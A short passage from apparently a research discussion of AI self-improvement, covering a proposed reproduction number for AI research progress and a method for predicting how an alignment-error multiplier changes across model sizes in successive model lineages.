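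Studies of AI progress suggest that trends in capability can also change. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a reproduction number for AI research, which determines whether the effect of a small improvement grows over successive development cycles (above 1) or fades (below 1). The number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and can fall back as research problems get harder. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) likewise cautions that gains over a limited number of generations do not imply sustained acceleration. If the rate of improvement can change like this, a multiplier for alignment error measured at one level of capability may not hold at the next.

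A team can test part of this in advance by holding out capability as another variable. It would run short lineages on smaller base models of several sizes, fit how the multiplier changes with size, and predict the multiplier for the largest model before running that model's lineage. Lourie and colleagues' scaling laws held up over roughly a tenfold increase in scale, which gives some idea of how far such a prediction might extend. But those laws predicted ordinary training performance with the data held fixed, and in a lineage a more capable model also generates different data for its successor.
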